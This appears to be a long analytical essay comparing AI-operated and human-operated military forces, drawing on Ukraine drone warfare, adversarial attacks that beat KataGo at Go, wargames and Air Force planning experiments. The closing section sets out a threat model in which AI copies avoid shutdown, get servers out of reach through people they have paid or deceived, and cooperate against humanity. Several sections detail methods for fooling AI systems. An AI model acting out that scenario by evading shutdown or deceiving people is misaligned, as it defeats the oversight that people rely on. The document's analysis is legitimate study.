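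Two accidents are too few to establish a failure rate, and tests are partly meant to find such faults. But both accidents happened in friendly water, with no jamming or enemy fire. Part of the problem was communication between the boats' own systems and another company's autonomy software. Such faults do not show that software is bad at tactics, but a boat that stalls in battle will be lost even if its tactics are good.

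Later trials have gone better. A boat running Shield AI's Hivemind software found a target and followed it without commands from an operator, according to GSMinfo, a Ukrainian technology site. Snake Island Institute's *Defense Tech Monthly Edition 11* (2026) reports that Ukraine has for the first time brought down a Shahed with an interceptor launched from a crewless boat. Neither result shows whether software would outfight the people who steered the Maguras, because following a ship is much easier than sinking one that shoots back, and launching from a boat mainly lets an interceptor start closer to the Shahed's route.

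### Hiding and finding

Drones may matter most for finding targets. In 2022 the political scientists Antonio Calcara, Andrea Gilli, Mauro Gilli and colleagues argued in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* that air warfare was still a contest between hiding and finding. An attacker has to find targets without exposing its aircraft, and a defender has to find the aircraft without exposing its radars and missile launchers. A side that does this badly suffers heavy losses, with or without drones.

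They tested the idea on the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh that had made drones famous. They found that drones were vulnerable to air defences and jamming and needed support from other forces. Drones did very well against armies that hid badly or lacked suitable defences, which resembles Biddle's explanation of the one-sided victory over Iraq in 1991. By this argument, a human-operated force would still have ways to counter AI-operated drones if it was skilful enough to use them.

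Some of the later fighting in Ukraine supports them. Russia can shoot down the vast majority of Ukraine's long-range drones around key targets by concentrating radars, missiles and guns there, according to Euromaidan Press (2025), which summarises research by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* gives RUSI's estimate of how many get through. If each drone has a 10% chance, independent of the others, Ukraine would need to send 29 to have a 95% chance of at least one reaching its target. Better terminal guidance would hardly change this, because it cannot help a drone that the defences have already shot down.

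Russian troops near the front have adapted too. Their vehicles and positions now have nets, extra armour and short-range jammers, and infantry learn to shoot at drones, according to Unmanned Airspace, also summarising RUSI. Most of these measures are simple, and an army can add them without AI. Jammers are much less useful against drones that use terminal guidance or a cable, but nets and armour work whether a person or AI is steering.

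Other evidence from Ukraine suggests that cheap drones have changed the contest more than Calcara and his colleagues expected. The drones in the three wars they studied were often fairly large aircraft that an army could afford only in modest numbers. Ukraine now makes millions of small ones, so it can search and attack continuously even while losing huge numbers of them. In May 2026 ISW judged that neither side could yet manoeuvre on a large scale. An army that has to scatter and stay under cover can survive, but gathering enough vehicles for an attack is very hard.

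Russia also cannot defend every target heavily, so moving more guns and missiles to an oil refinery leaves something else exposed. Hornets have made the roads behind the front dangerous as well. RUSI researchers believe that Ukraine can improve its hit rates again with good reconnaissance, jamming and the right mixture of weapons. Each side keeps finding remedies, which suggests that neither is defenceless.

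Russian forces increasingly use drones to search systematically for Ukrainian drone pilots, jammers, radars, command posts and artillery, according to RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*. More autonomy would protect the pilots by letting them launch from farther away and transmit less. An army might therefore hand more of the flying to software to lose fewer pilots, even if its best pilots still hit more targets than the software does.

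## Attempts to deceive and outplay autonomous systems

Ukrainian and Russian forces keep adapting to each other's drones with nets, cables and new tactics. People fighting AI-operated vehicles could also look for situations that the software handles badly and deliberately create them. Few tests so far have given people much chance to do this. Banger, the only pilot to face the winner of AlphaDogfight, had ten minutes. The board game Go provides better evidence, because researchers have spent years looking for ways to beat a program that plays far better than any human.

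### How a superhuman program can have a blind spot

KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then looks ahead from the most promising moves. Training adjusts the network to do better in the positions that come up in these games, so it learns little about positions that hardly ever occur in them.

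Such a gap barely affects average results. Let *q* be the share of games that reach a position the program misjudges, *f* its win rate in those games and *w* its win rate in all others. Its overall win rate is

(1 − *q*)*w* + *qf*.

Suppose the program wins 99% of ordinary games but always loses from the misjudged position. If one game in 10,000 reaches that position by chance, the overall win rate is 98.99%, and ordinary testing would almost certainly miss the problem. But an opponent who can steer 95% of games there would cut the win rate to about 5%.

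*Adversarial Policies* (2019) demonstrated this kind of attack on programs that controlled simulated humanoid robots. The researchers trained opponents against a fixed program. These opponents could not tamper with the program's input, but their movements created situations unlike those in its training, and it responded badly. However, the programs were below human level, so they may have been vulnerable just because they were weak.

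### The trap that beats KataGo

To test whether a much stronger program would be safer, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position but had no access to the network's internal settings. It started by playing random moves against early, weak versions of KataGo and faced stronger ones as it improved.

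The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo looked ahead little or not at all, and a simple rule against early passing stopped it completely. The researchers then trained a new attacker against the repaired version, and it found a more serious weakness.

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new attacker builds a small group that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring with moves that a human would easily find, but it often estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until one move before the capture, when the game is already lost.

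The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the Go program KataGo, an exchange ratio of 36 to 1, with KataGo set to play well above the level of the best human players. Yet the attacker is a poor Go player, and Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at the game, beat it comfortably. A program's record against one kind of opponent can therefore be a very bad guide to how it would do against another.

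Kellin Pelrine, another of the researchers and a strong amateur, studied the attacker's games and learned to set the trap without a computer's help. *Human games*, the team's record of these matches, shows that he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo customised by someone outside the team and then the strongest program available on a popular Go server. He lost the other game on points despite capturing the ring. At 95% confidence, these results are consistent with a true win rate as low as 68%. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, which would let a top human beat practically anyone. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* quotes him as saying that learning the method is "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult".

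The trap also works on programs that the attacking program never trained against, although people seem better at adapting it to new opponents. The attacking program won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, another superhuman program, while Pelrine won six of nine. The settings may have differed, but Pelrine also understood the idea and could adjust it. Other players have since used the trap against several programs, including FineArt, whose code is secret.

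Looking further ahead helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games with ten million steps of look-ahead per move. That much calculation takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. Software that adjusts an aircraft's controls 50 times a second is dangerous because of its speed, but at that speed it has no time to check its decisions this carefully.

### Attempts to repair it

David Wu, KataGo's developer, explains in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that ring-shaped groups vary enormously but are rare in self-play, so the network has too little data to learn them well. A commenter on *Go has been un-solved* suggests that the network learned a shortcut for counting the empty points next to a group, which works in more than 99.9% of cases but might count the same points twice on a ring. The commenter was a little over 70% confident in this explanation.

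In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games, 0.08% at first, from positions in which the trap was already under way. By May 2023 the original attacker lost all 50 games in one test. But Wu, writing as lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, had warned that most of the improvement was in positions close to the final capture, and that KataGo would need more training to recognise the danger many moves earlier, when it could still prevent the capture.

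Wang and colleagues retrained their attacker and began winning again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested later versions of KataGo and two other repairs. One was to alternate between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. The other was to replace KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which is better suited to connecting distant parts of the board. New attacks got through in every case:

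| Repair | New attack | Attacker's win rate | Program's look-ahead per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trap positions in training, to May 2023 | Ring | 47% | 4,096 steps |
| More of the same, to December 2023 | Ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| | Ring | 27% | 65,536 |
| | "Gift" | 91% | 512 |
| More of the same, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a small group | 42% | 65,536 |
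| | Elongated ring | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% | 65,536 |

All of these settings, except perhaps the transformer's, produce play well above human level. The transformer also lost, so KataGo's network design is unlikely to be the main cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues think self-play may be the cause.

Another trick, the "gift", exploits a rule against repeating an earlier position. KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones as though it could take one back, but the rule forbids the recapture. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions stay the same whether or not the rule applies. The rule almost never matters, so training did little to teach the network the exception.

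The repairs did make attacks harder. The elongated-ring attack won only 4% of games when the repaired program looked ahead 4,096 steps, and attackers needed more computing power for each gain than they had against the original KataGo. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

The defence generalised badly. The various rings look much alike to people, who can explain to a beginner how to avoid them all, but KataGo had to learn the variations almost one by one. The last version Tseng and colleagues tested was from May 2024, and KataGo has continued to train since, so the current version may be harder to trap.

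### A champion with a head start

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 after studying it for months, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He started with two extra stones, a handicap worth about 18 points. News accounts describe ordinary play by Shin and do not mention the ring.

Shin had expected about a 10% chance of beating KataGo, according to Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」…囲碁世界1位の申真諝九段、1敗の後に2連勝で逆転* (2026). He lost the first game after struggling with an unfamiliar opening move and later miscalculating, which lost him his lead. Two days later he changed his opening and steered the game into a long sequence that professionals know well. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that the sequence settled about a quarter of the board within 53 moves and left KataGo fewer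 ways to complicate the game. Shin won that game by 4.5 points and the next by 11.5.

Shin thought KataGo's weakness was that it "doesn't take desperate risks" when behind. The racing drone Swift also did not adjust its flying to whether it was winning, and a human who notices such a habit can plan around it. But Shin said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently even with a two-stone head start. A player who won only 30% of such games would win at least two out of three about 22% of the time. Shin considers an even game impossible to win at present.

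The handicap resembles a material advantage in war, such as a larger fleet or better missiles. A person with a large enough advantage can beat an opponent who makes better decisions. In an even game, a human has no hope of beating KataGo without knowing a trick like Pelrine's.

### A box, a tree and two somersaulting Marines

People can sometimes fool software after much less study. Scharre describes a test of a robot from DARPA's Squad X programme that was meant to warn infantry of people approaching. For six days, US Marines walked around in front of the robot so that engineers could train it. On the seventh, according to Business Insider, the robot sat in the middle of a traffic circle while the Marines tried to touch it without being detected.

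All eight Marines evaded detection by the robot. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one carried fir branches in front of him. Phil Root, a DARPA official, recalled in Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* that "you could hear them giggling the whole time". The robot's software had learned to recognise people walking, but its training had not included anyone somersaulting.

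The Marines needed one day to fool the robot, whereas the program that found the ring trap played more than a million games. The robot was much easier to fool because its training was so narrow. The Marines had also taken part in that training, so they knew what it had left out, which an enemy would have to guess. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not reflect what AI could do even in 2023, but he expected software to keep failing in unusual cases because people will always look for them.

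The exercise had no human sentry for comparison, but almost anyone would have noticed a box moving towards them with giggling coming from inside. A fairer test would use camouflage that might also fool people, and would give the software and human sentries the same cameras.

### Decoys

The Marine exercise tested only hiding, which works when an observer misses something real. Decoys work when the observer accepts something fake. A comparison of how well software and people detect decoys has to count both kinds of mistake, because an observer who is more cautious about fakes will also reject more real targets.

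Suppose an area contains 20 trucks and 20 decoys. Software set to attack whenever it is fairly sure a target is real might hit 18 trucks and 12 decoys, using 30 drones. With a stricter setting, it might hit 10 trucks and 2 decoys, using 12 drones. An army with plenty of cheap drones would probably choose the first setting and accept wasting more of them. Decoys are therefore more useful against expensive missiles than against cheap drones, whether a person or software picks the targets.

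AI control changes how mistakes are distributed. A decoy that fools 30% of pilots will waste about 30 of 100 attacks. If it has a 30% chance of fooling a program, and every drone runs an identical copy, it might waste all 100 attacks or none. The average is the same, but an enemy who can test decoys against a captured drone will use only those that work. Giving drones several differently trained programs would reduce this risk but would require more testing.

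Human operators are not always reliable either. According to the official account, several people checked the track of an American F/A-18 in 2003 and agreed that it was a missile. In 1988 the crew of the *Vincennes* misread accurate data. Neither case involved a decoy, but both show that people under pressure can accept a false conclusion, especially when they already expect an attack.

### What carries over to aircraft and drones

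It should be easy to build a dependable program for Go. Each player has a limited number of legal moves, both see the whole board, and KataGo is on average far better than any human. Tseng and colleagues conclude that dependable software will probably be even harder to build for messier tasks. That seems right, but the messiness may hinder attackers too. Pelrine could place every stone exactly where he wanted, while a pilot trying to lure software into a trap has to cope with wind, missed signals and other enemy aircraft.

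There is less evidence on flying software, and most of it concerns narrower attacks. *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility* (2022) reviews experiments in which researchers slightly altered the data fed to a learned control program. Changes too small for a person to notice could worsen its decisions, and some attacks drove it towards the worst available action. An enemy pilot usually cannot alter another aircraft's data directly, but false radar signals or decoy flares might have a similar effect.

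An enemy could also take away options, for example by threatening an aircraft's usual escape route. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested the general idea in small poker games and a few other simple settings. Removing well-chosen actions hurt self-trained programs more than removing random ones: 2.2 times as much in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in a related game with 5,531. More training did not help the programs recover. Air combat has vastly more states than these games, so the trend is suggestive at best.

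In a direct test, experienced pilots could practise against a fixed copy of an agent like Falco for several months, with engineers helping them look for its weaknesses, and then fight it under the original rules. If they still lost every time, that would be much stronger evidence for AI control in close-range gun fights than Falco's five quick wins over one pilot.

### Which side adapts faster

Suppose the human side needs *D* days to find a trick that works and the AI side then needs *R* days to repair its software. If the cycle repeats, the software is vulnerable for a share of the time equal to

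*R* / (*D* + *R*).

If an opponent finds a new trick 30 days after each repair, and each repair takes two days, the software is vulnerable about 6% of the time. If each repair takes six weeks, it is vulnerable about 58% of the time.

Repairs can be very fast when engineers know the cause. The X-62A team uploaded corrections while the aircraft waited to take off. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI agents attacked and defended the software of a simulated car and walking robot. Each agent had 40 minutes per session for the car and 60 for the robot. Some defences held, but some attacks kept working, and in the robot tests the attackers later began to target the new defences. The experiment was run only once on each machine, for eight rounds, with simple tasks such as a three-metre walk, so it shows how short a cycle of attack and defence can be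 but not which side would usually win.

Repairs take longer when the software has to learn from new data. Training KataGo to be nearly immune to the original ring attack took about five months. Wang and colleagues' renewed attack took 1,155 days of computing on one graphics processor, or about 12 days on a hundred. If those figures were typical, the software would be vulnerable more than 90% of the time. The attacker's advantage is probably smaller than that, because KataGo's developers devoted only a tiny fraction of its training to the problem, and the renewed attack won only about half of its games.

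Training systems against more varied attacks might also repair their weaknesses more effectively. *GPT-Red* (2026) found that language models trained against an attacker that was also learning became steadily more resistant, even to attacks not used in training. Language models are very different from fighter aircraft, but the result suggests that the failures in Go need not be permanent.

Once a software fix exists, copying it to a whole fleet is quicker than teaching pilots a new tactic. However, a fix can cause new mistakes, so a careful military would test how a program that chooses targets handles friendly and civilian vehicles before installing it. The time needed for testing may matter more than the time needed for retraining.

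The human side's greatest difficulty is finding the trick. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the ring before their attacker did. Wang and colleagues could play as many games as they wanted against a copy of KataGo that never changed. An army would keep its software secret and might update it often. But an enemy that recovered a drone with its computer intact could run the software in a simulator and train an attacker against it, unless the developers had made the software erase itself.

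Human pilots would therefore often need AI to find the weaknesses of an AI opponent, even if they flew every mission by hand. They would also need time to use what they learned. An army that fights with thousands of drones a month has many chances to do so, but a fleet that could lose most of its ships to the first salvo might have none.

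## Wargames and command-staff experiments

A side that wins most of the fights in a war can still run out of fuel, missiles or airfields. No country can stage a war between AI-operated and human-operated forces as a test, so militaries and think tanks play wargames, in which people command the opposing sides and referees or computers work out the results. The US Air Force has also timed its staff on planning tasks with and without AI.

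### What a wargame can show

Wargame designers have to decide how well each weapon works before anyone plays. If their rules give an AI-operated fighter a 75% chance of beating a crewed one, it will win about three-quarters of its fights in the game. That result is not evidence about real fighters. The game can still show what experienced people would do with such an aircraft and how an enemy might respond.

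Playing a wargame many times reduces the effect of luck. CSIS's *Lights Out?* describes a game about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan that the think tank ran 26 times. If one side won 13 of 26 identical games, the 95% confidence interval for its true win rate would be about 30% to 70%. Playing more games doesn't correct mistakes in the rules. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* distinguishes analytic games, which researchers design like experiments and run many times, from games that explore ideas or teach. The best-known games with uncrewed fighters are closer to the exploratory kind.

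### Uncrewed fighters and drones in a war over Taiwan

Several of these games come from the Mitchell Institute, a think tank that belongs to the Air & Space Forces Association and promotes air and space power. In July 2023 it asked operators, engineers and technologists from the Air Force and the defence industry to plan an air campaign to defend Taiwan. *The Need for Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Disruptive Air Warfare* (Gunzinger, Stutzriem and Sweetman, 2024) describes the plans of the three American teams. Each team chose from a set of imaginary uncrewed Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) and combined them with crewed fighters.

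All three teams first sent in large numbers of CCAs as decoys, jammers, sensors and missile carriers, to get China to reveal its air defences and waste missiles on cheaper aircraft. They placed some CCAs in the Philippines and Japan's Ryukyu Islands, where rockets could launch them without a runway. B-52 bombers released others from outside the range of China's defences. The teams accepted that they would lose many CCAs in the first few days, and later relied more on better ones that could return and fly again. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Wargames Show CCA Could Have Huge Influence in a Pacific War* reports that participants in the institute's games said the CCAs had made China fire large numbers of missiles.

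Very little of this depends on software that can outfight a pilot. If China had 600 long-range missiles and fired two at each aircraft it detected, a hundred decoys would use up a third of the missiles even if they flew badly. Gunzinger and colleagues expect CCAs to cost from a few million dollars to tens of millions each, so a decoy might cost more than the missiles that destroy it, but it could still be worth sending if the enemy was short of missiles.

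The players agreed unanimously that CCAs would not reduce the Air Force's need for crewed fighters. But they worked for the Air Force and its suppliers, and the game did not test their view, because no team had to fight without crewed fighters. The players also wanted ways to use CCAs with other uncrewed aircraft, not only in support of crewed ones. That would require more advanced and expensive autonomy.

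A later Mitchell game compared two possible American air forces in 2035. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Wargame Assessed USAF Force Mixes for a China Fight* reports that about 60 people took part, including airmen, industry officials and allies. "Team Doolittle" had the force that current plans would produce. "Team Mitchell" had fewer fighters but more bombers, CCAs and radar aircraft, as well as the F-47, a new crewed fighter. The institute's April 2026 report concludes that Team Doolittle would have failed to stop an invasion of Taiwan and that Team Mitchell might have succeeded. Every player preferred Team Mitchell's force. Because the two forces differed in so many ways, the result doesn't show how much the CCAs contributed, and shows even less about the software flying them.

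Stacie Pettyjohn, Hannah Dennis and Molly Campbell of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, ran a tabletop exercise for *Swarms over the Strait* (2024), their study of smaller drones in the same war. A companion report by Pettyjohn had concluded that drones in Ukraine were an evolution in warfare, not a revolution. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, beyond the range of most of the small drones that both sides use in Ukraine. *Why a drone war in Asia would look different from the one in Ukraine* reports that Taiwan could use such drones against troops landing on its beaches, while the United States could send thousands of larger ones against ships.

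CNAS wanted Taiwan to invest in "autonomous terminal guidance for contested environments", according to USNI News' *‘Hellscape’ Swarms Could Be as Cost Effective Taiwan Defense, Says Report* (2024). As in Ukraine, jamming would be a good reason to buy it even if a pilot with a clear link could guide the weapon just as well. Distance and water also make remote control harder. *How underwater drones could shape a potential Taiwan-China conflict* (O'Donnell, 2024) reports that the CNAS exercise pointed to underwater drones and more autonomy. Radio waves hardly penetrate seawater, so an underwater drone without a cable has to do much of its work alone.

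### Games about crises

Some games test whether AI would make war more likely. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), a study by the research organisation RAND, examined how autonomous weapons might affect deterrence. Deterrence used to depend on people understanding other people. The study finds that it now involves "a number of additional pathways", according to DefenceTalk, which reposted the findings. Presumably these include people interpreting machines, machines interpreting people, and machines interpreting each other. For example, a captain might slow down to show that he does not want to fight. If the software on the other ship did not recognise the signal, its speed might help it win a fight that neither government wanted.

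In early 2023, CSIS ran crisis games designed as a randomised trial, in which players were unsure how much AI a rival great power was using. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that different levels of AI had no observable effect on strategy. Players still tried to combine diplomatic, economic and military pressure. The games are better evidence of how people react to a rival's AI than of how an AI-operated force would fight.

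None of these games pits an entirely AI-operated air force or fleet against a human-operated one. Such a game should be possible, since *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore et al., 2020) describes a game of small-scale ground combat that included imagined AI capabilities.

The US Air Force may eventually build software for wargames between AI and human players. In November 2025 it asked companies for a system in which AI agents would represent "every entity" and could play against people, against one another or on mixed teams, according to *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026). *US Air Force debuts operational AI wargame system* (C4ISRNET, 2026) reports that the Air Force wanted simulations to run 10,000 times faster than real time, which would complete a 30-day campaign in a little over four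 minutes. In March 2026 the Air Force used its new WarMatrix system in a two-week wargame with more than 150 participants, according to *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (U.S. Air Force, 2026), but the system is meant to assist human planners.

Running simulations faster would not make their rules more accurate. An AI agent that played thousands of games might win by exploiting an error in the rules, just as agents trained in flight simulators learn tricks that fail in real aircraft. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force's studies and analysis, told an audience in November 2026 that the fog of war "is not something we really know how to incorporate". Leaving out this confusion probably favours software, which does best with complete and accurate data.

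### The DASH experiments

The Air Force has measured some of what AI adds to a command staff. In 2025 it held three experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Programmers had about two weeks to write tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and assign them targets. In each experiment the tools helped with a different part of their work.

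| Experiment | Task | Without AI | With AI, or AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide which actions are possible, allowed and desirable | Baseline | Decisions seven times as fast; three times as many valid solutions; similar errors |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose weapons for a target | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, not all viable |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Write a course of action | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans viable | Under a minute; 97% of the best tool's plans viable |

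In DASH 1, American and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario without the new tools and then a similar one with them (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). Because the tools always came second, practice may explain some of the sevenfold increase in speed, though it is unlikely to explain all of it. Half of the teams should have used the tools first to control for this.

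How much faster the AI was than humans in DASH 2 depends on the measure. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the AI was 400 times as fast per plan. But DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) quotes the officer in charge, Colonel John Ohlund, as saying that recommendations came 16 times as fast. Either speedup would be a big improvement if the plans were good.

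Some of the AI's plans looked sound but would have failed. Major General Robert Claude gave the example of assigning a heat-seeking weapon to a target on a cloudy day, when the weapon's sensor might not detect it (The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). This mistake is hard to notice because the weapon would suit the target in clear weather. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software was about as accurate as people. Both could be true, since people make mistakes too. In one case, only about 70% of a tool's recommendations were valid, though a single correction would have raised this to over 90%.

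Producing more plans can also create more work for the people who check them. Two of the companies' tools each generated over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. At ten seconds each, checking one problem's solutions would take a person 50 minutes, three times as long as people needed to write three plans themselves. The tools ranked their suggestions, so a person could check only the top three. If each had an independent 70% chance of being valid, at least one would be valid 97% of the time. But if the software ignored clouds, all three might fail for the same reason.

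DASH 3 produced the most impressive figures, 48% for people and 97% for the software. Henley does not give the number of plans in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, but luck is unlikely to explain the gap. Even if people had written only 25 plans and the software 33, the 95% confidence intervals would not overlap (about 28% to 69% for people and 84% to almost 100% for the software).

The 97% figure comes from the best of several tools, while 48% is people's typical performance. The test conditions are a bigger problem. Ohlund told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026) that the organisers had deliberately put people under stress and given them unfamiliar problems. Most of them knew air operations but also had to plan for ships, satellites and electronic warfare. People and software received the same roughly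 20-page briefing, but people forgot parts of it. The developers of the best tool had also reorganised the data and rewritten the text so that their software could use it. In a war, someone would have to do that work quickly, with reports that might be late or wrong.

The simulation did not fully include the weather either, and organisers announced effects such as closed airfields by hand. The 97% is therefore weak evidence that the software had overcome the kind of mistake Claude described. The tools faced hard planning problems, but the published results only rate the plans and do not show which would have beaten an enemy who reacted to them.

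Writing a course of action is one of 13 steps in producing a plan that a force can carry out. If each step took 19 minutes, the whole process would take a little over four hours, and cutting one step to a minute would save only 7% of that time. The Air Force hopes to write tools for the other steps. Ohlund said that none of the tools in DASH 3 was ready for operational use.

The experiments continued in 2026. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports faster decisions in another experiment that May, but analysis of the data was not yet complete. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes a later event in which a Space Force member led a mixed crew, but gives no speeds or error rates.

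### All human, human with AI, or AI alone

On these planning tasks, people without AI were slowest and, in DASH 3, produced the lowest-quality work. It is less clear whether AI alone would do better than people using AI. No published results from any of the three experiments compare people alone, people using AI and AI alone on the same problems.

The value of a human check depends on how good the software is. Suppose a person catches half of the bad plans but also wrongly rejects one good plan in ten. If 70% of the software's plans are viable, 81% of the approved plans will be. If 97% are viable, the check raises the share only to 98%, while still taking time and rejecting a tenth of the good plans. The operators in DASH 3 wrote viable plans less than half the time, so they might also miss many of the software's errors. But finding a mistake in a plan is often easier than writing a good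 one, and a person may know something that is not in the data.

The US Air Force is buying the mixed arrangement, and other forces seem to be doing much the same. Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance usually attack targets that a person has chosen, and Saab plans uncrewed aircraft that would fly with crewed ones. For now there are good performance reasons for this, because the planning tools do only part of the job and make mistakes that an expert might catch. Claude expects to need "a human in the loop for the foreseeable future" to make sure that plans are viable. These reasons will weaken if the software improves.

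Legal and political reasons for keeping people in control could remain even if the software made no mistakes. Someone has to answer for an unlawful attack, and a government may not want software to decide whether to start or widen a war. An Air Force officer quoted in Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* wants AI to free people for decisions "that require moral judgement". Harvard's Belfer Center thinks the United States is unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons against a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, because of the risk of escalation and because it is unclear how advanced AI models reach their decisions. It also expects the need for fully autonomous weapons to become more urgent as defences against drones improve, so military needs may conflict with political concerns.

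Habit and trust also matter, because an AI tool has no effect on a battle if people switch it off. Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions before they are comfortable with AI agents. According to The War Zone, a pilot in a DARPA test several years ago switched off an AI assistant, perhaps wrongly, because he was convinced that it would endanger him.

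### From single fights to a campaign

In Mitchell's wargame set in 2035, Chinese missiles threatened more American aircraft on the ground than enemy forces threatened in the air. An AI that flies better would not protect parked aircraft. Suppose a force of 200 aircraft loses six a day on the ground and four in the air. It would last 20 days. Using AI to halve the losses in the air would extend that to 25 days, while using shelters to halve the losses on the ground would extend it to almost 29.

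Both teams could have moved their aircraft out of range of most of the missiles, but each aircraft would then have flown fewer missions. Suppose a fighter cruises at 900 kilometres an hour, patrols for an hour and then needs four hours on the ground for fuel, weapons and repairs. Keeping one fighter on patrol takes about six fighters from a base 500 kilometres away and almost 11 from 2,500 kilometres away, even with enough tankers to refuel them. If two forces have the same number of fighters, the nearer one can therefore keep 1.7 times as many on patrol. Under Lanchester's square law, the more distant force's fighters would each have to be three times as effective to make up the difference.

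Uncrewed aircraft can partly avoid this problem. A CCA that takes off from a rocket launcher does not need a runway, and a force can spread many launchers over small islands. This advantage does not depend on AI, because a remotely piloted CCA could launch just as easily. Mitchell Institute's *Logistics While Under Attack* (2025) lists personnel, fuel, munitions and ground equipment among the things that both CCAs and crewed aircraft need, and warns that CCAs are not "cheap fighters" that could replace crewed ones. Running out of missiles at a base would limit AI-operated fighters there as much as human-operated ones.

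Intelligence can limit a force in the same way. Team Doolittle depended on long chains of satellites, aircraft and radio links to find distant targets, and an enemy could break them at many points. Team Mitchell's newer aircraft could find and attack more targets by themselves. Onboard software could make an uncrewed aircraft similarly independent, which would help more in a campaign with heavy jamming than in a duel where each side knows where the other is.

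Neither team had enough aircraft to sustain a long war at the rate it was losing them. After the first weeks, the outcome could depend on how fast each side replaced its losses. Pettyjohn calls the drone industries of the United States and Taiwan "quite weak" (Porter, 2024, *China Is Menacing Taiwan with Drone Swarms and US Is Playing Catch-Up*). A country that built twice as many drones could replace twice as many losses, whether humans or AI steered them.

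AI control has an advantage if trained people are scarcer than aircraft. Training a fighter pilot takes years, while a new aircraft can leave the factory with the software installed. In a short war fought with existing aircraft, neither side would have time to gain much from this advantage.

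## Arguments about far more capable AI

The software used in tests and wars so far has done limited jobs, such as flying a jet or steering a drone into a target that a person has chosen. Some writers expect AI that could also do the research, engineering and planning behind a war. Flight tests can't show whether human-operated forces would be defenceless against a country with such AI. But we can check whether each step in the arguments favours AI-operated machines or just the country with the better AI.

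### From better AI to military superiority

The "powerful AI" that Amodei describes could work by itself on tasks that take people weeks, act 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and run as millions of copies that cooperate. He compares it to a country of 50 million geniuses. He expects that if one country's military controlled such AI and no other country had an equivalent, the others would be "outsmarted at every turn", like mice in a war against humans.

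Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at the AI company OpenAI, gives a more detailed timetable in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects human-level AIs to take over AI research. Hundreds of millions of them could make a decade's progress in a year and produce superintelligence, AI far smarter than any person. In the chapter on war, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he predicts that billions of automated scientists would then make a century of military progress in less than a decade. Robots would build factories to produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones, and superhuman hacking would cripple much of the enemy's forces.

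At that pace, each year would bring at least ten years of normal progress, so a two-year lead in superintelligence would become a lead of 20 years or more in weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks even a few months might be enough.

According to one argument, AIs only about as capable as people could defeat humanity because there could be so many of them. Training such an AI takes far more computing than running it, so the computers that trained one could then run many copies. If they could run 300 million for a year, the copies would outnumber the US armed forces, including reserves, by more than a hundred to one, and could earn money to buy more computers. People might try to switch the AIs off, so the AIs would first need servers out of people's reach, perhaps obtained with help from people they had paid or deceived. A balance of power between countries would not protect people if the AIs on every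 side cooperated against them.

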